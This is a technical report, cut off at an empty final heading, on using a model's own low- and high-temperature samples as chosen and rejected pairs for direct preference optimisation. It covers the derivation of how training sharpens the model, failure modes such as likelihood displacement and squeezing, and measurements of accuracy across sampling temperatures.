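# Using a model's own low- and high-temperature samples as preference pairs for direct preference optimisation

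## How temperature pairs are made and what they assume

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in many different ways. Developers use this variation to train a model on preferences. They collect two answers to a prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favour it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for making this adjustment. Usually a person or another model has to read both answers to decide which is better.

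A simpler rule, the temperature label, ranks two of the model's answers regardless of their content. It prefers an answer sampled at a low temperature, which keeps the model close to its likeliest words, over one sampled at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. The closest published version is in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024), which trained summarisers on pairs of this kind but used a search for likely text instead of low-temperature sampling.

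### Sampling temperature

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the software uses them to draw the next token. Suppose a model has written "Take the tablet with" and the next token can only be "water" (probability 0.5), "food" (0.3) or "milk" (0.2).

The temperature T divides the scores before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are squared to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the same steps with square roots bring the three probabilities closer together.

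| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| food | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| milk | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

These modest differences per token compound over an answer. If the same probabilities applied to ten tokens in a row, the model would pick the most likely token every time in about 1 in 66 answers at T = 0.5 and about 1 in 6,500 at T = 2.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, which is what sampling approaches as the temperature falls to zero. Dividing by a temperature of exactly zero is impossible, so software that offers "temperature 0" usually switches to greedy decoding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes how greedy decoding can miss a good continuation that follows an unlikely first word. Beam search reduces that risk by extending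 several partial answers at once and returning the one with the highest overall probability. Truncation drops unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.95.

Truncation matters a good deal at high temperatures. A high temperature raises the probability of unsuitable tokens, which at any given point make up nearly all of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Without truncation, a high-temperature answer may therefore be bad in an uninteresting way, by turning into nonsense. Tight truncation, however, may leave it hardly different from a low-temperature answer.

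### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a replacement for a longer procedure, in which developers collect human comparisons, fit a separate reward model that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. DPO needs only the preference pairs and two copies of the language model, one that is trained and a frozen one called the reference model.

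The method assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, the probability that the judge prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is one point higher and 95% if it is three points higher. Under this model, judges can sometimes pick the worse answer, but they do so less often as the gap in quality widens.

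Rafailov and colleagues then worked out which model would be the best solution to the older procedure. They found that such a model already carries the scores in its probabilities: the score of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model makes it than the reference did, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Write C for the chosen answer and R for the rejected one, p for the probability that the training copy gives to a whole answer and q for the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The loss for one pair is then

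loss = −log σ( β · log[p(C)/q(C)] − β · log[p(R)/q(R)] )

The first logarithm is positive if training has made the chosen answer more likely, and the second is positive if training has made the rejected answer more likely. Their difference, multiplied by β, is the margin. The function σ converts the margin into the probability that the model assigns to the label, and −log makes the loss small when that probability is high. At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives one half, and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. Each update then raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

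The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on training from feedback that the loss can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer loses probability faster.

Beta controls how far the model may move from the reference. Suppose training continues until the model gives the label a probability of 90%, which takes a margin of about 2.2. With β = 0.5, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow 81-fold. With β = 0.1, they must grow about 3.5 billion-fold. The second figure is less extreme than it looks, because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, and over 200 tokens the growth comes to about 12% per token. A smaller beta thus allows, and in effect requires, a larger move for the same label, which makes beta important when the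 labels are doubtful.

### Where the labels normally come from

The DPO loss does not depend on who or what decided that C beats R. People decided in the original pipeline, but according to Lambert, most DPO training now uses preferences from a strong model. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the developers sampled four answers per prompt at T = 1.0, had gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They also removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that DPO would not simply learn a preference about length.

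When a question has a checkable answer, checking the sampled answers can determine which ones are preferred. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen had its intended effect, sampled five answers per input at T = 0.8 and paired those that reached the correct verdict with those that did not. The 880 inputs produced only 559 usable pairs, partly because an input yields no pair when its answers are all correct or all incorrect.

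Preference labels can also come from how the answers were made. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a developer who asks a model for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The first poem becomes the chosen answer to the full prompt, and the second becomes the rejected one. Nobody needs to compare the poems, because the model never saw the condition when it wrote the second.

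The temperature label belongs to this family, but it is less well justified. In the goldfish case, the chosen answer was based on information that the rejected one lacked. In a temperature pair, the same model answers the same prompt with the same information, and only the randomness of the sampling differs.

### The recipe

1. Collect prompts. They need no model answers and no answer key.
2. For each prompt, sample one answer at a low temperature and one at a high temperature from the model that is about to be trained.
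3. Mark the low-temperature answer as chosen and the high-temperature answer as rejected, without looking at either.
4. Train the model on the pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of it as the reference.

Greedy decoding or beam search can replace low-temperature sampling in step 2. Choi and colleagues used beam search for the chosen summary and ordinary temperature sampling for the rejected one. If the two answers are identical, the model learns nothing from the pair, because the two logarithms in the loss are equal whatever probabilities the model assigns. If the answers are equally good and differ only in wording, the pair still trains the model to prefer the low-temperature wording.

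The recipe is easy to confuse with a more common practice, in which a developer samples at two temperatures just to get two different answers and then has a judge choose between them. The pipeline in NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* does this with one model at temperatures of 0.9 and 0.3. If the judge prefers the answer sampled at 0.9, that answer becomes the chosen one. Good results from such a pipeline reflect the judge's choices as much as the answers themselves, so they do not show that the lower-temperature answer should have been preferred.

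### Why anyone would want it

The most obvious reason to label pairs by temperature is money. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with delivery typically taking about six weeks. A temperature label costs nothing beyond generating the two samples. The saving is much smaller when compared with an AI judge. A chapter summary on synthetic data from the publisher Manning describes AI feedback as a substitute for human labels at a fraction of the cost, and a team that can afford to run DPO can usually afford to have a model judge the pairs.

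Privacy may matter more in some settings. A hospital that wants to tune a model on patients' messages may not be allowed to show them to a labelling firm or send them to a judge model on another company's servers. Temperature pairs can stay on the machine that made them. A judge model on the hospital's own hardware would also keep the messages private, if the hardware can run one.

Another motive is distrust of the judges. Choi and colleagues argue that people comparing summaries often overlook factual errors, and that models can exploit flaws in automatic metrics. Lambert lists other biases that models pick up from preference data, including biases towards flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting. Manning's summary gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased. These problems are reasons to look for another source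 of labels, but they don't show that temperature is a better one. A model that learned to flatter or ramble in earlier training may well do so in its most likely answers.

### What the label assumes

The method assumes that a model's more probable answers are better. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) identified the same assumption behind every decoding method that searches for the likeliest text, and showed it failing. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was asked to continue a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, while plain sampling at T = 1 drifted into gibberish. The experiment shows that text can be too probable as well as too improbable, though the loops may not carry over to a modern assistant, since GPT-2 is weak by current standards and open-ended stories are a hard case.

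In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) call it too simple to argue that a model should give correct continuations more probability than incorrect ones because most of its training text is correct. Choi and colleagues rely on a narrower earlier finding that beam search gives the summaries most faithful to their source. That finding is a sensible basis for a summariser, but it gives little evidence about advice, arithmetic or fiction.

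The recipe only requires the low-temperature answer to be better than the high-temperature answer more often than it is worse, so the most likely answer need not be the best one. Label accuracy measures how often the preference labels are right. It is the share of pairs, among those whose answers differ in quality, in which the answer marked as chosen is the better one. In the tablet example, suppose one token is drawn at T = 0.5 and another at T = 2. If the correct word is "water", the low-temperature token is the correct one in 73% of the pairs with exactly one correct token. If the correct word is "food", label accuracy drops to 40%, which is below chance, because lowering the temperature makes "food" less likely.

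Whether the method works depends partly on how often the low-temperature answer is better on real prompts, and for which kinds of prompts. DPO learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and low-temperature answers differ from high-temperature ones in more than quality. The results therefore also depend on what the model learns from these pairs, both when the label is right and when it is wrong. These questions are hardest to answer for prompts with no answer key or trusted judge, which is where the method is most tempting. The DPO loss measures agreement with the labels, so it can fall steadily while the model learns to say "water" on every leaflet that calls for food.

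## What DPO learns from a temperature label: the derivation and its limits

A model trained on temperature pairs will move towards "water". How far it moves depends on the two temperatures and on beta. A short formula gives the distance if there are unlimited pairs for every prompt, the model can represent any set of probabilities, and training continues until the loss can fall no further. Real training meets none of these conditions, and some of the departures do more damage than the formula predicts.

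### The ideal result

For a single prompt, let a be the lower temperature and b the higher one. As before, q is the frozen copy's probability for a whole answer, and p is the trained copy's. At the two temperatures, the frozen copy's probabilities are q_a and q_b. We sample the chosen answer from q_a and, independently, the rejected answer from q_b.

Now suppose that someone sees two answers, A and B, in random order and has to guess which one came from the lower temperature. Either A came from q_a and B from q_b, or the other way round. The probability that A is the low-temperature answer is therefore

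q_a(A) · q_b(B) / [ q_a(A) · q_b(B) + q_a(B) · q_b(A) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by q_a(A) · q_b(B) turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r(A) − r(B)), with the score

r(y) = log[ q_a(y) / q_b(y) ]

The pairs thus fit the preference model behind DPO exactly, although nobody has preferred anything. An answer has a high score if it is much more typical of the low temperature than of the high one. Putting this score into Rafailov and colleagues' solution gives the model that minimises the loss:

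p(y) ∝ q(y) · [ q_a(y) / q_b(y) ]^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved this formula for chosen and rejected answers from any two independent sources. They did not apply it to temperature, so the calculations that follow are original to this report.

Suppose for now that temperature acts on whole answers, so that q_a(y) is proportional to q(y)^(1/a) and q_b(y) to q(y)^(1/b). All the terms are then powers of q, and they combine into one:

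p(y) ∝ q(y)^E, where E = 1 + (1/a − 1/b)/β

Since a is lower than b, the exponent E is above 1. The trained model is therefore a sharpened version of the original, with more probability on the answers that were already likely. Sampled at temperature 1, it behaves as the original would at temperature 1/E.

### How far the model moves

NVIDIA's pipeline sampled at 0.3 and 0.9, but a judge chose between the answers. If the temperatures had determined the labels, E would be 5.4 with β = 0.5 and 23.2 with β = 0.1, equivalent to temperatures of about 0.18 and 0.04. Plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the low-temperature answers alone, would give an exponent of 1/0.3, or 3.3. DPO goes further because it learns the difference between the low- and high-temperature answers and exaggerates it, so the trained model ends up at a lower temperature than either set of answers.

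The tablet example shows the effect on a single word. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the difference 1/a − 1/b is 1, so E is 3 when β = 0.5 and 11 when β = 0.1.

| Next token | Before training | Fine-tuned on cold answers | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| food | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| milk | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00004 |

If "food" is the correct word, the model gives the right advice in 30% of its answers before training and in 17% or 0.4% afterwards, depending on beta. Both values of beta are well within the range that developers use. Pan and colleagues put common settings at 0.03 to 0.1, which is at or beyond the more extreme column.

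The formula depends on the two temperatures only through 1/a − 1/b, so the chosen answers need only be sampled at a lower temperature than the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, chosen answers sampled at T = 1 and rejected answers sampled at T = 2 give an exponent of 6, so the model becomes much sharper even though every chosen answer came from its normal distribution. Lowering the lower temperature can increase the difference far more than raising the higher one. Starting from 0.3 and 0.9, raising the higher temperature to 2 increases the difference from 2.2 to 2.8, and raising it further can never take the difference past 3.3. Lowering the lower temperature to 0.1 instead increases the difference to 8.9.

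Pan and colleagues found a different imbalance when they trained real models, with the quality of the chosen answer affecting the results more than that of the rejected one. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a reward model to rank five answers to each. They then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that initially scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation. When the rejected answer was always the worst, choosing the best answer instead of the second-worst raised the score after training from 25.8 to 36.5. The score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when they always chose the best answer and varied the rejected one. If this carries over to temperature pairs, a hotter and worse rejected answer cannot make up for a mediocre chosen one, and the chosen one can only be as good as what the model already writes at a low temperature.

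### Reversing the labels

If the labels are swapped so that the high-temperature answer is the chosen one, the formula predicts a much worse result than a more varied and slightly less reliable model. The sign of the difference flips, so the exponent becomes 1 − (1/a − 1/b)/β. In the tablet example, it is −1 with β = 0.5 and −9 with β = 0.1.

A negative exponent reverses the model's ranking. At −1, "milk" rises to 0.48 and "food" to 0.32, while "water" falls to 0.19. All three words are sensible, so the reversal only produces bad advice here. In a real vocabulary the least likely tokens are nonsense, and a model that fully optimised the objective would write nonsense almost all the time. With temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9, the exponent stays positive only if beta is above 2.2, far higher than developers normally set it.

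The formula predicts that a model trained on reversed labels will collapse even for prompts on which the low-temperature answer is usually worse. So if that model collapses and the one trained on normal labels does not, the difference does not show that the temperature label tracks quality. Random labels are a better control. In the ideal case they leave the model unchanged, because each answer is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in a pair.

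### Sampling one token at a time

The exponent assumed that temperature acts on whole answers. Ordinary software applies it to each token separately and rescales the probabilities at every position before moving on. The score of an answer then becomes a sum over its positions:

r(y) = sum of [ (1/a − 1/b) · log q(token) − log Z_a + log Z_b ]

Here q(token) is the probability of the token given the text before it. Z_a is the sum of the model's token probabilities at that position after each is raised to the power 1/a, and Z_b is the same sum for 1/b. The two Z terms make the score measure how likely a token is relative to its alternatives at the same position. Without them, the formula would give the same exponent as before.

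If the next word could be any of 100 names, each with a probability of 1%, every name keeps that probability at every temperature. Both temperatures produce the same mix of names, so the pairs contain no signal about which name to use. The Z terms exactly cancel the rest of the score, leaving zero. The score is also zero where only one token is possible. Temperature labels therefore teach the model something only where more than one token is possible and some are more likely than others.

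Suppose a model begins a story with "A girl called" 60% of the time, followed by one of 100 equally likely names and then a fixed ending. The other 40% of the time it begins with "The king" and continues in a fixed way. Each story about a girl has a probability of 0.6%, while the story about the king has a probability of 40%. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and β = 0.5, tempering whole answers would reduce the total share of stories about a girl from 60% to about 0.03%. Tempering one token at a time would raise it to 77%, because the temperature affects only the choice between the two openings.

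The correction does not always make the outcome gentler. DPO scores whole answers, so an opening can become more or less likely depending on what can follow it. For example, suppose two openings are equally likely, but one is followed by fixed wording and the other by a choice with the same odds as water, food and milk. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal optimum makes the second opening about 7.8 times as likely as the first, because the choice that follows it helps distinguish low-temperature answers from high-temperature ones. An answer of several hundred tokens contains many such choices, so the single exponent is a rough guide to the strength of the pull and not a prediction for any particular sentence.

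Top-p truncation causes problems when the developer applies it to only one side of the preference pairs. If only the high-temperature answers are truncated, a rare token outside the cut can appear only in chosen answers, and its ideal score is infinite. If only the low-temperature answers are truncated, any token outside the cut can appear only in rejected answers, and its ideal probability falls to zero. Keeping the same set of tokens on both sides, and changing the temperature only within that set, avoids both problems.

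### Why the label adds no information about the world

A temperature label cannot add information that the model lacks. Once the developer has picked the prompts, the model and the two temperatures, a random number generator determines everything else, including which answer gets which label. A human judge who knows that a tablet must be taken with food can add such information, and so can a program that runs a piece of code and finds that it crashes.

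Suppose a regulator changes the advice for a drug from "take with water" to "take with food". An unchanged model will produce the same pairs with the same labels before and after the change, so someone who already has the model and the prompts learns nothing more about the correct advice from the pairs. The prompts may contain new facts, for example if each one includes the current leaflet, but the label still does not show which answer follows the leaflet correctly.

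Performance can still change, because a model may encode a good answer without giving it very often. If the model gives its three options the probabilities in the tablet example on each of 100 questions, and its first option is correct on 60 questions, its second on 30 and its third on 10, then sampling at T = 1 gives 41% correct answers on average. The ideal DPO result raises this to 52% with β = 0.5 and to 60% with β = 0.1. The gain would show up on a benchmark, but the model has learned no new facts. It only gives its first option more consistently, including on the 40 questions where that option is wrong.

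Greedy decoding would have scored 60% on the same questions without any training. A fair test should therefore compare the trained model with the original at a low temperature as well as at T = 1. With longer answers, the trained model could still outperform the original at a low temperature. If the chosen answers came from beam search, for instance, training could teach the model to write such answers without the search. Training also changes weights used for every prompt, so what the model learns from easy questions may alter its answers to hard ones. Apple's simple self-distillation, which fine-tunes a model on its own samples without pairs, and training that rewards a model's own confidence both depend on this gap between what a model encodes and what it usually writes.

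### Greedy answers and single pairs

The exponent contains 1/a, which grows without limit as the lower temperature a approaches zero. If the chosen answer comes from greedy decoding, it is the same every time and wins against every other answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite gap in scores makes a win certain. The loss therefore keeps falling as the model moves more of its probability onto the greedy answer, and beta does not stop this at any point.

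Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this as a general weakness of DPO. In their simplest case, the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and one always beats the other. The DPO optimum gives the winner 100%, however strong the setting meant to keep the model near the reference. They then simulated three options, with one record each of A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. In ten runs of 18,000 training steps each, DPO moved all the probability to A at every value of that setting.

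Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives each pair a target and penalises the model for overshooting it. The loss is proportional to the square of

log[p(C)/q(C)] − log[p(R)/q(R)] − 1/(2β)

where C is the chosen answer and R the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one grow 148-fold and then stop. With β = 0.5 they grow 2.7-fold. In the case with two equally likely answers, the winner ends up with 99.3% or 73%, so beta again does the job it is supposed to do. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four options and no language model. It would limit how far a wrong temperature label could push a model, but the push would still be in the wrong direction.

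Avoiding greedy decoding does not fully solve the problem, because the recipe normally produces just one pair per prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that an answer that would win 80% of comparisons may well win all of them if the dataset has only a few. With one comparison, the winner always has a perfect record. The ideal exponent depends on each prompt having enough pairs to show how often the cold and hot temperatures produce the same answers. With a single pair, the exponent is no longer a limit, and the loss for that prompt keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. In practice, the model stays closer to its starting point because developers stop training early and the same weights have to fit thousands of other prompts.

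### Why the rejected answer dominates

The DPO loss can fall because the chosen answer becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that the second change can lower the loss much further. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The chosen answer can become at most 2.5 times as likely, since no probability exceeds 1, but the rejected answer can become a hundred or a million times less likely. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum whatever happens to the chosen answer, as long as that answer keeps some probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability also contains a factor of one divided by that probability, so the loss becomes steeper as the probability shrinks.

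Whole answers of realistic length start with tiny probabilities, which leaves the chosen answer's probability more room to grow. Temperature pairs reduce that room, because low-temperature answers consist of tokens to which the model already gives high probability. If a greedy answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer can become at most 1.4 billion times as likely. At β = 0.1, a 90% probability for the label requires the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one to grow 3.5 billion-fold, so the rejected answer's probability must fall to supply the rest.

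Cho and colleagues looked for this effect by training a small language model, Qwen 0.5B, on 1% of UltraFeedback. They went through the data 100 times, which is far more than usual and makes the long-run behaviour easier to see. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, the rejected ones faster, so the model must have moved probability to answers in neither group. In a smaller test with four prompts and four possible answers to each, DPO also raised the probability of some answers that had never appeared in a pair.

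Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. The mixture cannot fall to zero, so lowering the rejected answer's probability soon stops improving the training objective. Bounded-DPO scored higher than DPO on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions, with both the small Qwen model (27.2 against 25.3) and a 7-billion-parameter version (74.3 against 72.7). The small model also scored higher with Bounded-DPO on grade-school mathematics (30.0 against 27.5). Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so these modest gains are weaker evidence than the training curves, which show a large, steady fall in both probabilities.

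### Where the lost probability goes

If both answers in a pair become less likely, something else has to become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. They studied it in a simple setting, where a model reads a statement and gives a one-word reply, such as "Yes" or "Never", to show whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred word, ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts per word pair.

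The probability of the preferred word fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. Sometimes this did no harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of the word, such as "yes", took its place. The results were much worse when the two words had similar meanings. When the same model was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When a smaller model, OLMo-1B, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

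This happens because a model stores each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. DPO moves the model in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. If the chosen word is "Sure" and the rejected one is "Yes", the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning of agreement. What remains may point towards words with a different meaning. Pan and colleagues prove that an answer missing from the data keeps its probability during DPO, but their proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's score separately. In a real network the answers share weights, and Razin and colleagues' tests show that this can change the result substantially.

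For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured similarity with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). It sums the model's internal vectors over each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect, so even when two answers are worded differently, they can be similar enough for DPO to make the chosen one less likely.

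Their largest experiment closely resembles the temperature recipe. They sampled two answers per prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. A judge model ranked refusals higher, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so most labels ranked one acceptable reply above another. The DPO training was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

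Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random. This is a concern for temperature labels, which also rank two answers of the same kind on grounds unrelated to their quality. A hospital could start with a model that nearly always declines to suggest a dose, train it on pairs of equally good refusals, and end up with one that suggests doses. The experiment shows that training on pairs with no quality difference can do harm, but not how often temperature labels would do so, because it did not use different temperatures for the two answers.

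In the same work, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented it, but the refusal rate improved less than with filtering. Computing the score requires only the model, so a developer could filter temperature pairs this way without a judge. The filter would remove pairs that are risky to train on but would not identify mislabelled ones.

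### What happens when the rejected answer is already unlikely

High-temperature answers contain tokens that the model would rarely write at T = 1, and lowering their probability has a side effect. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) traced how training on one answer changes a model's predictions about others. They found that lowering the probability of an unlikely answer moves probability from nearly all the other answers to the most likely one. They call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on answers from another source makes even the desired answers less likely.

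The effect follows from the softmax. Suppose the tablet example has a fourth token, "gravel", with a probability of 0.001 taken from "milk". An update that lowers the log-probability of "gravel" reduces its raw score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the score of "water" rises most. After one large update, the probability of "water" has gone from 0.50 to 0.56, while "food" has dropped from 0.30 to 0.28 and "milk" from 0.20 to 0.16, even though the update penalised only "gravel".

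By contrast, an update of the same size against "milk" in the original example lowers its probability from 0.20 to 0.07, while "water" rises to 0.62 and "food" rises slightly to 0.31. Pushing down a likely token frees probability for the others, whereas pushing down an unlikely one frees almost none, so the top token's gain has to come from the other alternatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states the general trend that the less likely the rejected answer is, the more the likeliest answer gains and the more the rest lose.

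The chosen answer counteracts this only at the first token where the two answers differ. There, the upward push on one token and the downward push on the other leave the scores of the remaining tokens unchanged. After that, the two answers have different preceding text, so the rejected answer's later tokens receive only a downward push. If the high-temperature answer drifts into a strange sentence, training pushes down one unlikely token after another, and each push makes the model's most likely token at that point even more likely.

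DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but this doesn't protect it from the problem at the start of training, because the weight depends on how far the model has moved from the reference and it has not yet moved. A rejected answer that the model would write once in a billion attempts therefore starts with the same weight as one it would write often. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, also attributes squeezing to such easy negatives, meaning rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from good ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but DPO often fails to shrink the update enough to match.

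*SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole answers and derives that penalising an unlikely answer concentrates probability on the single most likely one. The derivation again treats each answer's score as separately adjustable, so it gives the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in multiclass logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, which suggests that neither DPO nor language models are the root cause. The paper also argues that pushing rejected answers down does harm only once they are extremely unlikely. Weakening the push on every rejected answer equally would therefore lose useful signal as well.

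For temperature pairs, squeezing pushes the model in the same direction as the label. The ideal optimum already favours the likeliest wording, and unlikely tokens in the rejected answers strengthen this effect. A developer can reduce it by choosing a more moderate high temperature or by truncating the rejected answers. But both changes make the two answers in a pair more alike, so they are more likely to be two versions of the same refusal.

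## Measurements: are lower-temperature answers better?

At ordinary settings, current models are about as accurate at a high temperature as at a low one. Large differences appear above a temperature of 1, mostly because some models stop producing readable text.

### Temperature sweeps

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, tried a range of sampling temperatures and found that none matched the gains from fine-tuning a model on its own samples. They used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and measured pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 ranged only from 41.3% to 43.5% across all the temperatures they tried. For their other models, the difference between the best and worst temperatures was 1.5 to 3.0 points.

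Temperature affects factual recall just as little. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 questions. The share of answers that recalled everything the question asked for changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, which is within chance variation. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, scored 15.8% at T = 0 and 16.0% at T = 1.

Some models do worse at higher temperatures. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, but the others declined when they answered without a reasoning phase. The largest drop was from 54% to 42%, for ministral-3. On mathematical problems, *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 32.1% correct at temperatures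 of 0.4 and 0.7, 31.4% at 0 and 29.5% at 1. The peak at moderate temperatures means very little, because with only 156 runs per temperature it is just one correct answer above the result at 0.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found much the same. According to that review, Renze and Guven (2024) found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not affect performance on multiple-choice problems. It also reports that *The Good, the Bad, and the Greedy* (Song et al., 2025) found that the gap between greedy decoding and sampling on reasoning benchmarks varies from model to model.

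### From accuracy to label accuracy

Apple's figures give a rough idea of how often a temperature label would be right. Suppose the lower temperature was the best in the sweep (43.5% of answers correct), the higher one was the worst (41.3%), and the two answers in a pair are independent. The low-temperature answer is then the only correct one in 0.435 × 0.587 = 25.5% of pairs, and the high-temperature answer is the only correct one in 0.565 × 0.413 = 23.3%. About 49% of pairs differ in correctness, and the label is right in about 52% of those.

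Telling such a label from a coin toss takes about 1,900 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, or about 3,900 pairs in total. With n pairs of that kind, the 95% interval around the measured label accuracy is roughly ±1.96 × √(0.25/n). The unrounded label accuracy is 52.25%, so the interval must be narrower than ±2.25 points to exclude 50%. Someone also has to check all 3,900 pairs against an answer key, which the temperature label was meant to make unnecessary.

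The independence assumption is unrealistic, because two answers to the same problem will usually both be right if it is easy and both be wrong if it is hard. At its recommended settings, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 42.4% of the problems in one attempt and 53.5% in at least one of five attempts. If every problem had the same 42.4% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 94% of them.

These two figures also limit how often the two answers in a pair can differ in correctness. The four extra attempts add 11.1 points. The second attempt must add at least as much as any later one, so it adds between 2.8 and 11.1 points. That gain is the share of pairs in which the first answer is wrong and the second is right. The opposite order is equally common, so between 5.6% and 22.2% of pairs differ, well below the 49% expected if the two answers were independently right or wrong.

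With fewer pairs that differ, the same gap in accuracy gives a higher label accuracy:

label accuracy = 1/2 + (c − h) / 2D

Here c and h are the accuracies of the low- and high-temperature answers, and D is the share of pairs in which only one answer is correct. If pairs sampled at two temperatures differ in correctness about as often as pairs sampled at one, a 2.2-point gap between c and h gives a label accuracy between 55% and 70%. This is well above 52%, but there are correspondingly fewer pairs to learn from. For any D, right labels outnumber wrong ones by only 2.2 per 100 pairs. In at least 77 of the 100, both answers pass the tests or both fail.

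### Opposite effects on different questions

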